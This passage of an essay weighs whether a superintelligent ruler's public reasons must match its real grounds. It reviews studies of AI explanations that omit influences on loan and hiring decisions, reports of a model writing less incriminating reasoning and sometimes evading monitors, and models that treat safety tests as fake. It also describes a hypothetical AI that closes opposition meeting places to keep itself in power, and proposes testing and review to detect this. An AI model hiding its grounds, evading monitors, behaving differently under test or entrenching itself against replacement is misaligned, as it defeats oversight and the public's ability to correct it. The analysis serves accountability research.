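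Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers for keywords that refer to the hint, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. These figures are not enough to support Young's suggestion that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. A hint can appear in a chain of thought without being described as an influence, and a final answer is usually short and devoted to why the chosen option is correct. The gap still matters to anyone who sees only the answer, as a person refused a loan usually would.

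### Decisions that turn on an unmentioned fact

Loan applications rarely contain hints about the answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore tested ordinary features of applications, using much the same method as with the 200 pairs of stall licences. They had seven models decide whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. To avoid testing only factors that researchers already suspected, they had another model read 30 sample cases per task and propose factors that might influence a decision. The procedure then produced two versions of each application, one with a proposed factor and one without.

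The researchers reported a factor as an *unverbalized bias* if the flips favoured one side by more than chance would explain and the model cited the factor as a justification in no more than 30 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. They counted a response that dismissed the factor as irrelevant as citing it, which favoured the model.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed 2,500 loan applications. Adding a sentence saying that the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, a net change of about 90 decisions. The model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in the version it refused, and as outweighed by good credit in the version it approved. A loan officer who read only one of these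 explanations would have found nothing wrong with it.

In the hiring task, several models favoured women, or candidates whose names suggested they were black, by about 3 to 5 points. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only for a systematic shift and leave open whether a given shift is unfair. The effects were small, and most decisions did not depend on these factors. But when one system handles millions of applications, a small effect can decide many cases, and readers could not tell from the explanations which cases these were.

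### Explanations that help predict behaviour

All these experiments look for failures. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) think this gives an incomplete picture. They also think that tests based on tricking a model will become less informative as models get harder to trick. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model diagnoses heart disease and gives the patient's age as the decisive reason, an observer should be able to predict its diagnosis for a younger patient with the same symptoms.

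They collected 7,000 pairs of cases from seven sets of data on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in each pair were real or realistic and differed only slightly. An observer, itself a language model, saw the first case and the answer that the tested model had given, then predicted its answer to the second. It did this once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. The measure of faithfulness is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

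(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if an observer is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the score is 30 per cent. A score of 100 per cent would mean that every prediction was correct with explanations, and a negative score would mean that explanations made the observer's predictions less accurate.

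All 18 models scored above zero, with results between 11 and 36.5 per cent. Their explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This counts against the idea that a model explains itself only as an outsider would. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The addition case shows that this knowledge has gaps, and even the highest score leaves most of the observers' mistakes uncorrected.

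Some explanations made prediction worse. Between 5 and 15 per cent were "highly misleading", meaning that all five models acting as observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although the principle would have required it to go straight both times. The two answers together suggest that it preferred to spare the women. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

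As with the ruler's five closures, the first answer looks principled on its own, and only the comparison exposes it.

### A newer model that writes less down

The models in these studies were already behind the leading ones when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI uses other AI models to check its systems' chains of thought and actions for signs of misconduct, and it calls how well this works *monitorability*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection in tests, it sometimes succeeded.

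OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from such instructed tests, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The tests without any instruction to evade are more relevant to whether ordinary explanations are faithful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer technical account of the model, describes tests in which a second model monitored Astra at work and answered questions about what Astra had done. In some of these tests, OpenAI changed something in Astra's situation, for example by adding a hint, and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced Astra's answer.

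When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it did worse with Astra than with the earlier model across most lengths of reasoning. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, some nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the difference largely disappeared in several tests but remained in others. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. Turpin and colleagues found the same pattern in much weaker models three years earlier.

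On the same health questions, however, Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than the earlier model's had, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement in faithfulness. What Astra writes while working has become less informative in most of the tests, but what it tells the user has improved in at least a few, so it would be too simple to say that its stated reasons have become less honest. These are OpenAI's measurements of its own product, though a company has little obvious motive to exaggerate a result as unwelcome as falling monitorability.

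### How much can a model report?

An explanation can omit a factor because nothing connects that factor to the part of the system that produces explanations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's models for internal information that the models can put into words. For each word or word fragment a model can produce, they estimated which internal pattern, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later. They could then list the words a model was "poised" to use at any moment, whether or not it used them.

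When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, internal patterns for "halfway" and "done" appeared in the model as it counted, although neither word was in the request or the answer. Other experiments suggested that the model also reasons with such patterns. According to Anthropic's summary, a model that could not use them still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost its more advanced abilities.

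Gurnee and colleagues conclude that language models can report and reason with a small set of their representations, but cannot report much of their other processing. A model may therefore be unable to meet a demand to disclose everything that influenced it, as people sometimes are. The method is approximate, and it finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word. It also does not establish that the factors missing from explanations, such as an applicant's religion, are ones that a model cannot report. If they are, asking the model more insistently will not help, and only tests like the paired applications will find them.

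### Is an unfaithful explanation a deception?

The hint and loan experiments measure whether a factor influenced an answer and whether the text mentioned it. They do not detect an intent to mislead. Arcuschin and colleagues say that the omissions they found undermine oversight, whether deliberate or not.

Some evidence suggests that many misleading explanations are not attempts to conceal. Mayne and colleagues checked which features of a case, when changed, were most likely to produce highly misleading explanations. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing the person's education made such explanations about 1.4 times as likely and changing their occupation about 1.25 times, while changing race, sex or age made almost no difference. If the models were hiding prejudice, one would expect race and sex to have the largest effect. The models seem to have had most trouble describing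 how they used the information that mattered most to the task. This fits difficulty in explaining better than concealment, though the results for moral dilemmas, where social values had a slight effect, fit it less neatly.

There is also evidence on the other side. Astra could sometimes avoid detection when told to, which shows that it can shape what it writes, but not that it does so habitually. Gurnee and colleagues found active patterns for words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" during safety tests in which the model's text did not explicitly state any such strategy. An active pattern for a word does not amount to an intention, since someone who resists a temptation also has it in mind. Those who think that AI systems have no intentions at all would say that they cannot deceive, and that the omission is a defect like the parking meter's.

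Inferring how a superintelligence would explain itself is harder still, because none of the tested systems is one and the trends among them conflict. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became steadily more faithful with size in the Qwen 3 family, but they found no clear trend among the leading commercial models. OpenAI thinks that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning than its predecessor. If that continues, more capable systems may leave less written reasoning to check, but a single comparison between two models is weak evidence for that forecast.

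Tests of behaviour may also become less reliable. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model sometimes represents its situation as "fake" or "fictional" during a safety evaluation, and that removing these representations can bring out harmful behaviour that was otherwise hidden. If a researcher submits 200 pairs of nearly identical applications, the test is easy to notice. A system that recognised it could treat both applications in each pair alike, then go back to refusing the opposition's stalls once the test was over.

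## Do acceptable reasons justify a superintelligence's rule if it decides on other grounds?

Suppose the riverside town gives the ruler's powers to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. The system closes the market and cites the flood risk. The risk is real and great enough to justify the closure, and everyone can accept it as a reason, but the system decided on other grounds.

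In the benevolent variant, the system favours whatever will improve people's characters, on a view of good character that many townspeople reasonably reject. In the self-serving variant, it favours whatever keeps it in charge, and the people who meet at the market want to replace it with an elected council.

The flood risk must be a different consideration from the one that led to the closure, not a simpler description of it. A superintelligence might use millions of measurements of rain, soil and riverbank to make a forecast that no human could follow, then announce that the market floods too often. The announcement would leave out nearly all of the calculation, but the townspeople would still learn from it what counted in favour of the closure. In the case considered here, the flood risk is real, but it is not what led to the closure.

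If the system has beliefs, it is presumably competent enough to see that the flood argument is sound. It then resembles the ruler in case B, who believes the stated reason but acts on another. If it has no beliefs, investigators can still test what led to its decisions, as researchers have done with models that assess loans.

People who care about public justification could respond in three ways. On the *reasons-only view*, the closure needs only a sufficient public reason. On the *explanation view*, legitimate rule also requires that people can find out how the ruler used its power. On the *veto view*, a ruler may act on hidden grounds as long as it never acts without a sufficient public reason.

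### Is a good reason enough?

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, defend the reasons-only view in its plainest form. They argue that explaining a decision requires its operative (or "motivating") reasons, but justifying it requires only good (or "normative") reasons for it. They conclude that people can trust an AI system that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain how it works.

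Babic and colleagues reach this view partly because they think that popular methods of explaining AI decisions fail. One program, LIME, takes a single decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, and builds a much simpler model that would also have refused that applicant. It then explains the refusal by the factors the simpler model used. But the simpler model approximates the original only around that one case, so another applicant would need a different one. Babic and colleagues call the resulting explanation a rationalisation. They would rather ask directly whether good reasons support the decision.

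They compare this with an appeal in an American court. The appeals judge checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons, but does not investigate the trial judge's true motives. The comparison only partly supports their view. Appeals courts also overturn rulings by judges who had money at stake in the case, however good the written reasons. Appeals courts don't examine motives partly because other rules already keep the most suspect judges off cases.

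Babic and colleagues' comparison with medicine has a similar limit. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues say that people trust such drugs because of clinical trials and regulators, and that nobody would trust an approved drug if they believed the regulator had no interest in patients' safety. So trust in something opaque depends on the aims of whoever vouches for it. Regulators can vouch for a drug, but a ruling superintelligence may have nobody above it to approve its orders.

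Another of their examples raises a harder problem. They imagine a fair and fully transparent system for allocating donated organs, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system can destroy trust in it. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one liver, and the system passes over the one who drives a red sports car. The other patient's need is a sufficient reason for the decision, but the driver plainly has a complaint.

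Babic and colleagues can explain this complaint, because the justification they propose covers the whole distribution of expected benefits and harms, and no acceptable argument supports a distribution that penalises red cars. But the complaint is then about the rule and its effects on everyone, not about the one liver. If the superintelligence has closed only one market, there may be no distribution to examine yet.

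### Why justification may not be enough

Lazar (2022) defends the explanation view in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. He thinks anyone who holds power over others must be able to explain what they use it for, how they use it, and what gives them the right to it. A *mere justification* shows that a decision was permissible but not how or why it came about, so it meets only the first of these requirements.

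To answer the other two, a ruler must keep to limits and procedures that the community has set, and must have the community's authorisation. Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to tell whether the ruler meets these conditions. People who can't tell whether a ruler is breaking the rules can't hold it to them. They also don't relate to it as equals if they have no way to know whether it treats them as equals.

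Lazar illustrates the need for visible authority with a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. The next day, a constable tells a passer-by to pick up some litter. The draw did select this constable, but the passer-by cannot find that out, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

Lazar also considers someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and for whom, by chance, everything goes well. He thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. In the same way, a town that cannot know why its ruler acts is less self-governing, even if the ruler acts well.

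This account helps explain why something seems wrong in case B even though the closure protects the traders. Lazar says that a person subject to a well-justified decision often has no valid complaint about it, but that the rest of the community does, because its members have a right to determine who exercises power and how. A trader whom the closure saves from drowning may have little to complain about as a trader, but she has the same complaint as everyone else as a member of the town.

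Lazar considers the objection that accuracy may matter more than explanation, since patients would rather have a mysterious treatment that works than a less effective one that doctors can explain. He replies that this argument would also excuse a wise dictator, whom people have good reason to overthrow "just because he's a dictator". He also thinks medicine is a special case, because trials can verify the treatment, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors share their patients' interests.

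A superintelligence might meet the first of these conditions when it forecasts floods, since people can watch the river. It could hardly do so when predicting which pastimes will improve the town's character, because people disagree about what counts as an improvement. In the self-serving variant, its interests also differ from those of the people it governs.

Another objection is that nobody really knows why humans decide as they do either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* gave this some support. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* denies that human and AI decisions are equally opaque. Lazar thinks the objection is too pessimistic about human reasoning, and adds that officials can explain their decisions without analysing their private motives. They can show which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they presented, whether they treated like cases alike,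 and who authorised them.

This reply leaves a gap, because the superintelligence could close the market to scatter its opponents and still satisfy nearly everything on the list. It could commission a flood survey, follow the correct procedure, publish a sound rationale and act within its legal powers. Elsewhere Lazar goes further. He wants the powerful to make the right decision for the right reasons, and he wants explanations of AI systems to show which features drove the result. His argument therefore counts against acting on a hidden reason, but the explanations he accepts from human officials might not reveal it. Asking whether similar cases were treated alike is most likely to expose it, but that is hard to answer from a single closure.

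He also considers the objection that some systems stop working if people know how they operate, because people will take advantage of the rules. He replies that a ruler owes explanations to the political community, and can meet this duty by explaining sensitive decisions to elected representatives in private, as an army might. This would allow a superintelligence to hide its exact flood thresholds from the traders if it showed them to the town's representatives, but not to hide its real grounds from everybody.

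### Other views of AI and public reason

Reuben Binns was among the first to apply public reason to automated decisions. According to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024), he proposes that public reasons give common ground to people who run such systems and people who disagree with the results, and so limit what the decision-makers may do. Lazar cites Binns when he asks whether justifications could take the place of explanations. But Binns's proposal is compatible with any of the three views, because a rule about which reasons people may appeal to does not settle whether those reasons must have driven the decision.

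Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects that Binns appeals to a standard beyond political dispute, which leaves citizens to receive justifications passively. She wants officials to defend an automated system in public, where opponents can contest their reasons and sanctions can follow. Some of those reasons may be partisan. Her view is closer to ordinary politics than to Rawls, and it puts more weight on whether people can contest a reason than on whether everyone can accept it.

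Pamuk is also wary of explanations of single decisions, because whoever provides them can choose what to reveal. A child protection agency might tell parents what they would have to change to get their child back, such as moving house. That helps the parents, but it also gives the system power over how they live, and they can't know why it named that change. The superintelligence could likewise tell the traders, truthfully, that it will license a new market on the hill, and leave out that the hill has no room for meetings.

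She therefore mainly demands that the whole system be justified, including its goal, the measure it maximises and how it distributes benefits and burdens. She discusses the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy of 2025, which used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. When officials revoked visas, they first cited a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. Students did not see the evidence against them, and the public did not learn how officials were using the AI. Even with an accurate account of one student's case, the public would not have known whom the policy was singling out.

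### Public reasons as a veto

The veto view is less demanding than the explanation view. The ruler may keep its grounds secret, but it must drop any order that lacks a sufficient public reason. Fumagalli's religious citizen behaves this way, since she would give up her cause if she ran out of secular arguments.

A veto removes one objection to the reasons-only view, that the ruler may have been right by luck. Lazar worries about decisions that are only accidentally justified, because people are not secure under a ruler who happens to get things right. Under a reliable veto, the market closure is not justified by accident, because the system would have left the market open if the riverbank had been safe, however much it favoured closure.

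The table shows how the views differ. In both columns the flood risk is in fact great enough, and the system hides what led it to close the market.

| View | It would have closed a safe market too | It would have left a safe market open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons-only | Justified | Justified |
| Veto | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
| Explanation | Not legitimate | Not legitimate |

A veto also makes the hidden ground harder to find. If investigators resubmit the case with a safe riverbank, the decision changes, just as it would if flooding were the real reason. But what permits an action is different from what counts in its favour. A driver on her way to the coast stops at red lights and moves off at green ones, but the green lights don't explain why she is going there. To find out what favoured the closure, investigators would have to change who meets at the market.

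### Ten closures in one district

The weakness of the veto view is clearer in a series of decisions. Suppose the town must clear one site for floodwater every winter for ten years. Each time, eight sites would serve equally well, two of them in the Weavers' Quarter, where most supporters of an elected council live. The system chooses a site in the Weavers' Quarter every winter.

Each closure passes the veto, because the town has to clear a site and the chosen one is as good as any other. But if the system had chosen at random among the eight sites, it would have picked the Weavers' Quarter a quarter of the time. The chance of its doing so ten times in a row is about one in a million (1 in 4^10).

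People would have been just as suspicious had another district lost all ten. If the eight sites are always divided equally among four districts, the chance that *some* district loses all ten is four times this figure, about 1 in 262,000. The pattern also shows only that the choice was uneven, not that it was hostile. Always clearing the site nearest the builders' yard could produce the same result without any political motive. But the public would then have learned that distance from the yard, not flood risk, determined who lost their buildings.

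The flood risk explains why the town cleared a site at all, but not why it chose this one over the other seven. In the earlier example of the 40 dangerous meeting places, the ruler was free to choose which dangers to act on. Here, even a ruler who deals with every danger can single out one group, because the public reasons are equally strong for all eight sites.

Ties of this kind may be common. Stone and Mittelstadt argue, against Binns, that public reasons are too general to settle the detailed choices in designing an automated system. In their example, a system predicts which defendants will reoffend. Someone has to decide how many people it may wrongly keep in jail to prevent one more crime, and reasonable people weigh wrongful detention against crime differently. Public reasons support every option equally in the ten closures, whereas in the jail example people disagree about which option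 those reasons support. In both cases something other than a shared reason has to settle the choice, and a hidden ground can settle it without triggering the veto.

Defenders of the veto view can extend the veto to whole series of decisions. The system would then need a sufficient public reason for the distribution of closures as well as for each closure, and no such reason supports putting all ten in one district. Babic and colleagues and Pamuk suggest something similar when they ask for a justification of how benefits and harms fall across a population. This is a good fix, and defenders of the reasons-only view should adopt it too.

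The repair has limits, though, because a careful system would not clear all ten sites in one district. If five of the ten sites it cleared were in the Weavers' Quarter, the residents would bear twice their expected share, but an even-handed choice would produce a result at least that lopsided about 8 per cent of the time. A longer record would help. If the Quarter lost 300 sites out of 1,000 instead of the expected 250, chance would be a poor explanation, but the people who wanted a council would already have lost those 300 sites.

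A veto also does nothing about inaction, because it stops orders that lack a public reason but does not require the system to issue every order that has one. The system could build flood walls for other districts and leave the Weavers' Quarter until last, or never survey the river there. Deciding not to build a wall may need no order, so nobody would ask for the reason behind it.

### Does competence make sincerity unnecessary?

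A superintelligence might make so few mistakes about floods that the argument from rulers' fallibility would lose most of its force.

Competence alone does not give anyone the right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine someone who invests brilliantly and cares about a friend who wastes money. This person would manage the friend's finances better than the friend does, but isn't entitled to take them over. The argument applies equally to a sincere superintelligence, so it doesn't show that rulers must act on the reasons they give.

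Competence also includes skill at persuasion, which strengthens the case for sincerity. Suppose that 100 of 200 proposed policies are sound, and that an ordinary government can make a convincing case for 95 of the sound ones and 30 of the unsound ones. People who hear a convincing case should then raise their confidence that the policy is sound from 50 to 76 per cent, since 95 of the 125 convincing cases are for sound policies.

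A more persuasive government can make a convincing case for more of the unsound policies. The table shows what happens to people's confidence.

| Sound policies with a convincing case | Unsound policies with a convincing case | Confidence after hearing a convincing case |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 95% | 30% | 76% |
| 95% | 60% | 61% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% |

In the bottom row, people learn nothing from the flood argument, however compelling they find it, because they would have found an argument for the opposite policy just as compelling. The flood risk still justifies the closure, but they can no longer distinguish this closure from the one in case D, where the danger is too small to justify it.

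Two things could keep their confidence higher. First, some claims are easy to check. Even a brilliant speaker would struggle to persuade traders that the river is above a step they can see is dry, so the bottom row fits claims about distant effects or fair trade-offs better than claims about the height of the water. Second, people might know the system's record. If 98 per cent of its past policies have proved sound, they could start with 98 per cent confidence in the next one. But that confidence would come from the record, and the system's arguments would add nothing to it. The record would also be a poor guide if the system had never before faced a decision that threatened its own position.

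Sincerity changes the result much more. Suppose the system is just as persuasive, but argues for a policy only when it assesses the policy as sound, and its assessments are right 99 per cent of the time. It would then argue for 99 of the 100 sound policies and one of the unsound ones. If it convinces people 95 per cent of the time in both groups, those who find its case convincing should be 99 per cent confident that the policy is sound.

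In the example of the unreliable ruler and the engineers, the ruler's agreement made a difference of only 7 percentage points. Whether the superintelligence means what it says makes a difference of 49 points, because its judgement is so much better. People therefore have more reason to want sincerity from a more capable ruler, at least in the sense that it believes what it says. A system without beliefs can meet an equivalent standard by never arguing for anything its own assessment rejects.

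This does not support the motivation requirement. A system that argued only for policies it judged sound could still have closed the market for another reason, and its flood argument would be just as reliable. The traders would know that the river is dangerous, but not why the system closed their market. The calculation also assumes that they know the system is sincere, but a persuasive, insincere system would claim to be sincere too.

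### When the hidden ground is benevolent

A benevolent superintelligence can leave people with less control over their town without harming anyone. Suppose it uses its view of good character to settle 30 ties, each between two equally justified options, such as where to put benches, when schools open and which festival gets the square. There are more than a billion possible combinations, and the townspeople live with the one that suits a doctrine they never chose. They may be happier as a result, but like the person who prospers by following horoscopes, they have less control over how they live.

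How serious this is depends partly on the hidden ground. If the system settled ties by choosing whatever prevented the most illness, it would be relying on a reason everyone could accept. Its fault would be hiding that reason, which it could correct by telling people. But disclosing its view of good character would not make that view acceptable to people who reasonably reject it.

Disclosure would still help, because the town could then decide what to do. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, under which each citizen has equal influence on collective decisions, even where people will never agree. A majority might vote for quieter streets and fewer markets. Strict defenders of public reason would object if the only argument for the policy was that haggling is vulgar. But the losing voters would have had the same say as everyone else, and they could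 try again at the next election. The secret version of the policy denies them both the equal say and the chance to reverse the decision, which is a stronger objection to it than the general charge of paternalism.

The veto view is most plausible for a benevolent system that never acts without a sufficient public reason, spreads burdens fairly and uses its view of character only to place benches. Such a system would do little damage, and many towns would probably put up with it. They would still have no say in where the benches went, and the explanation view is right that this is a loss of self-government, though a small one.

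### When the hidden ground serves the ruler

A system is self-serving here if its decisions favour its own continued control, whatever produced that tendency and even if it is not selfish in any human sense. It might also serve someone else. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the firms that design automated systems make real policy choices that nobody authorised them to make. Their example is Northpointe, whose risk scores influence which defendants American judges detain before trial. A superintelligence that closed markets to protect its developer's contract would also count as self-serving here, even if it gained nothing itself.

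The closures pose a special problem because they weaken the people who could replace the ruler. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which people must be able to withdraw. Each closure in the Weavers' Quarter has a sufficient public reason, but together they make it harder for the town to withdraw its authorisation. Someone who applied the reasons-only view to each closure separately would approve every step towards a ruler whom nobody could remove. A benevolent system that prefers quiet streets would make itself harder to remove only by accident, if at all.

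The town could not fix this by approving the arrangement afterwards, either. A vote means less once one side has lost its meeting places, and people may come to accept a ruler because they depend on it. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the more an institution becomes part of daily life, the more reluctant people are to question its legitimacy. They warn against treating public acceptance as proof that power is legitimate. People could widely accept a system that controls both the floods and the opposition, even if its rule were illegitimate.

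The traders should still move their stalls off the riverbank. Stone and Mittelstadt observe that apartheid South Africa's government was illegitimate, yet there was an overriding reason to let it enforce the law against murder. An illegitimate ruler's flood order can likewise deserve obedience. But the soundness of the flood argument gives the traders no reason to leave the system in power.

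## What would tie a ruler's decisions to its stated reasons?

A town that can't know its ruler's motives can still limit their effect. It could hold the ruler to each stated reason in later cases, or require decisions to rest only on published criteria. It could also have outsiders test which factors affect the decisions, or let a separate body reverse orders whose stated reasons fail.

### Holding the ruler to its reasons

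The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995), and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), that people who give a reason for a decision commit themselves to more than that decision. This is because a reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. If a man says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast, he implies that he carries one whenever rain is forecast. If he says he gives to a charity because it feeds starving children, a friend can fairly ask him to support another charity that does the same, and if he refuses, he has to explain why.

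Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people rely on the reason, so it is wrong to drop it without explanation, though a relevant difference or a stronger consideration can justify departing from it. On his account, the commitment doesn't depend on motive, so a judge is committed to her stated reason even if she never believed it. Schauer thinks that many judicial opinions, perhaps most, defend decisions that judges reached partly on other grounds, and that the importance of judicial candour is exaggerated.

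Suppose the ruler closes the riverside market because a 12 per cent yearly chance of a dangerous flood is too high. The same reason would count against any other market in the town with an equal or greater chance of such a flood.

| Market | Yearly chance of a dangerous flood | What the ruler's reason implies |
|---|---|---|
| Fish quay | 15% | It must close too, unless the ruler can name a relevant difference |
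| Horse fair | 12%, but it meets only in August, when the river is low | It may stay open, since the danger comes when nobody is there |
| Cattle market | 7% | Unclear, because the ruler has not said how small a risk is acceptable |
| Hill market | 0% | The ruler cannot close it for this reason |

If the fish traders are the ruler's main supporters and he leaves the quay open, other traders can object without knowing his motives. He must close the quay, reopen the riverside market or point to a difference, such as a flood wall. Discursive integrity would require him to answer for what he says about floods, and Schauer's commitment also covers his actions.

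The ruler could still close the hill market for another stated reason, such as fire risk. But that would commit him to closing every market that burns as easily, and any other pretext would bind him in the same way. A stated reason gives less protection when several choices are equally good. After the ten winter closures, for example, the residents of the Weavers' Quarter would have to demand a separate reason for the choice of site.

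Somebody must also be able to enforce the commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court struck down agreements that kept members of some races from buying houses. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own act when courts enforce it. That reason would also cover a landowner who calls the police to remove trespassers because of their race, but the Court did not apply it to such cases, and no higher court could make it do so. Schauer says people call decisions like *Shelley* unprincipled because the court seems not to have taken its own reason very seriously.

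Officials can avoid large commitments by giving narrow reasons. A ruler who closes "markets with wooden stalls below the third step" may have described only one market. Narrow reasons can also be prudent. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, warns that judges tend to see the case in front of them as more typical than it is, so they may state reasons that work badly in later cases. *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) argues that an earlier decision does not lay down a rule, and that later judges are bound only to treat it as correct on the reasons present in that case. On this view, the ruler could keep the fish quay open because it feeds the town, without implying that he was wrong to close the riverside market. This is more sensible than applying his words rigidly, but it makes it easier for a dishonest ruler to evade the reasons he gave.

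Consistency also does not make a reason sufficient. The ruler in case D could keep his commitment by closing every market with a trivial flood risk, but that risk would not justify any of the closures.

### Deciding by public criteria alone

The town could instead list the considerations that count and exclude all others. The list might include the chance of a flood, its likely depth and the time needed to clear the stalls. Joseph Raz calls a reason for not acting on some other reason an *exclusionary reason*. Such a reason applies even when the excluded consideration is a good one.

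If the exclusion works, only public reasons can influence the closure, so the town gets what the motivation requirement demands without examining anyone's motives. This is hard with a human ruler, who will probably recognise the market even if a clerk removes its name from the file. The town has more control over what an AI system receives, though a system that has learned enough about the town might recognise the market too.

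When a fact is removed, other facts may still carry some of the same information. Suppose 25 per cent of the traders support the opposition, and 70 per cent of these supporters live in the Weavers' Quarter, compared with 10 per cent of the other traders. A system may need a trader's address to estimate how quickly she could clear her stall. If she lives in the Weavers' Quarter, the system can raise its estimate of the probability that she supports the opposition from 25 to 70 per cent.

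Exclusion also makes decisions less accurate. Suppose 20 of 100 riverside sites are dangerous. A system that uses every available measurement might identify 19 of them and wrongly close 2 safe sites, while a published three-factor formula identifies 15 and wrongly closes 8. The town could reduce these errors by allowing any evidence about flooding while still forbidding aims other than flood safety, but that would also allow more facts that can stand in for a trader's politics. The list of criteria may also omit a good public reason. If the riverside market is the only place where poor families can buy cheap bread, a ruler bound by the three criteria can't take that into account.

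Whoever writes the criteria may also have a hidden reason for choosing them. If the opposition's market has a 12 per cent flood risk and the ruler's friends trade at one with 10 per cent, a threshold of 11 per cent lets him close only the opposition's market. The town should therefore have someone else draft the criteria and, if possible, settle them before anyone knows which markets they will close.

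One proposal would have the public do this drafting. The AI company Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that a private company lacks the authority to choose principles that will govern everyone. Under his proposal, citizens would write the principles through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and developers would have to use them in training every frontier model that operates in the jurisdiction. Abiri calls this a thought experiment because it assumes that the training method works as its developers claim. He also concedes that public principles do little to reveal the reasoning behind a particular decision, so citizens would know which reasons ought to count but not whether the market was closed for those reasons.

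### Testing with matched cases

Independent examiners could find out more by changing one fact and running the decision again, as researchers do when they test whether an AI system's explanations are faithful. The examiners should themselves choose which facts to change, keep those choices secret, and test the version of the system that the town uses. They should also mix the test cases with ordinary ones, so that the system can't easily behave better during a test.

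Detecting a small effect takes many cases. In the example of the stall licences, 200 pairs were enough to detect a nine-point disadvantage for members of the opposition. If the disadvantage were only one point, and 7 per cent of pairs got different decisions for any reason, including chance, examiners would need about 5,500 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. They can test an AI system on that many pairs, but they can't expect a human ruler to treat 5,500 imaginary closures like real ones.

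Matched cases work best for decisions that a system makes often. A self-serving system might decide thousands of licences fairly and act on its hidden reason only when a campaign to replace it needs a place to meet. To detect this, examiners would have to think of that situation and simulate it convincingly.

### A body that can reverse decisions

To reopen the market after a discrepancy is found, the traders need a body that can examine the ruler's stated grounds and cancel the order. It could cancel the order if the flood risk is too small to justify closing the market, or if the ruler has left a more dangerous market open without explaining why. Like a court, it could also look for evidence that the stated reason is a pretext.

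In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) describes what such a body would need. People should be able to challenge a decision easily and get an impartial "second look" by a published deadline. Reviewers should have the power to correct decisions and a guaranteed right to see the record, including material about the AI model where the decision depends on the model. A public register should show how appeals have changed the rules. Abiri warns that review can become merely for show. The board that Meta set up to review its decisions about online speech has made the company more transparent, but relying on Meta can limit the board's independence, its access to data and the effect of its rulings.

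Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, in which power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that its holders exercise it rightfully. Public justification requires more. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made Chinese respondents see government policies as more legitimate. Legal form had this effect even for online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger one. A ruler might therefore be seen as legitimate because of its well-drafted orders and polite hearings while hiding why it closes markets. The reviewers Abiri demands, with real access and power, are a better safeguard than public belief in a ruler's legitimacy.

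Review usually comes late. If the reviewers take six months, the traders may have sold their stalls before they win. Suspending each closure until the review is over would be reckless with the river rising, but the town could let emergency orders take effect at once and expire after ten days unless the reviewers confirm them. The ruler could still reissue a cancelled order with better reasons, as the SEC did after *Chenery*.

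### Which kind of sincerity can each enforce?

The arrangements enforce different parts of what people mean by sincerity. The table assumes that the people who operate them are honest and competent.

| Arrangement | Is the reason sufficient? | Did the ruler believe it? | Did it move the ruler? |
|---|---|---|---|
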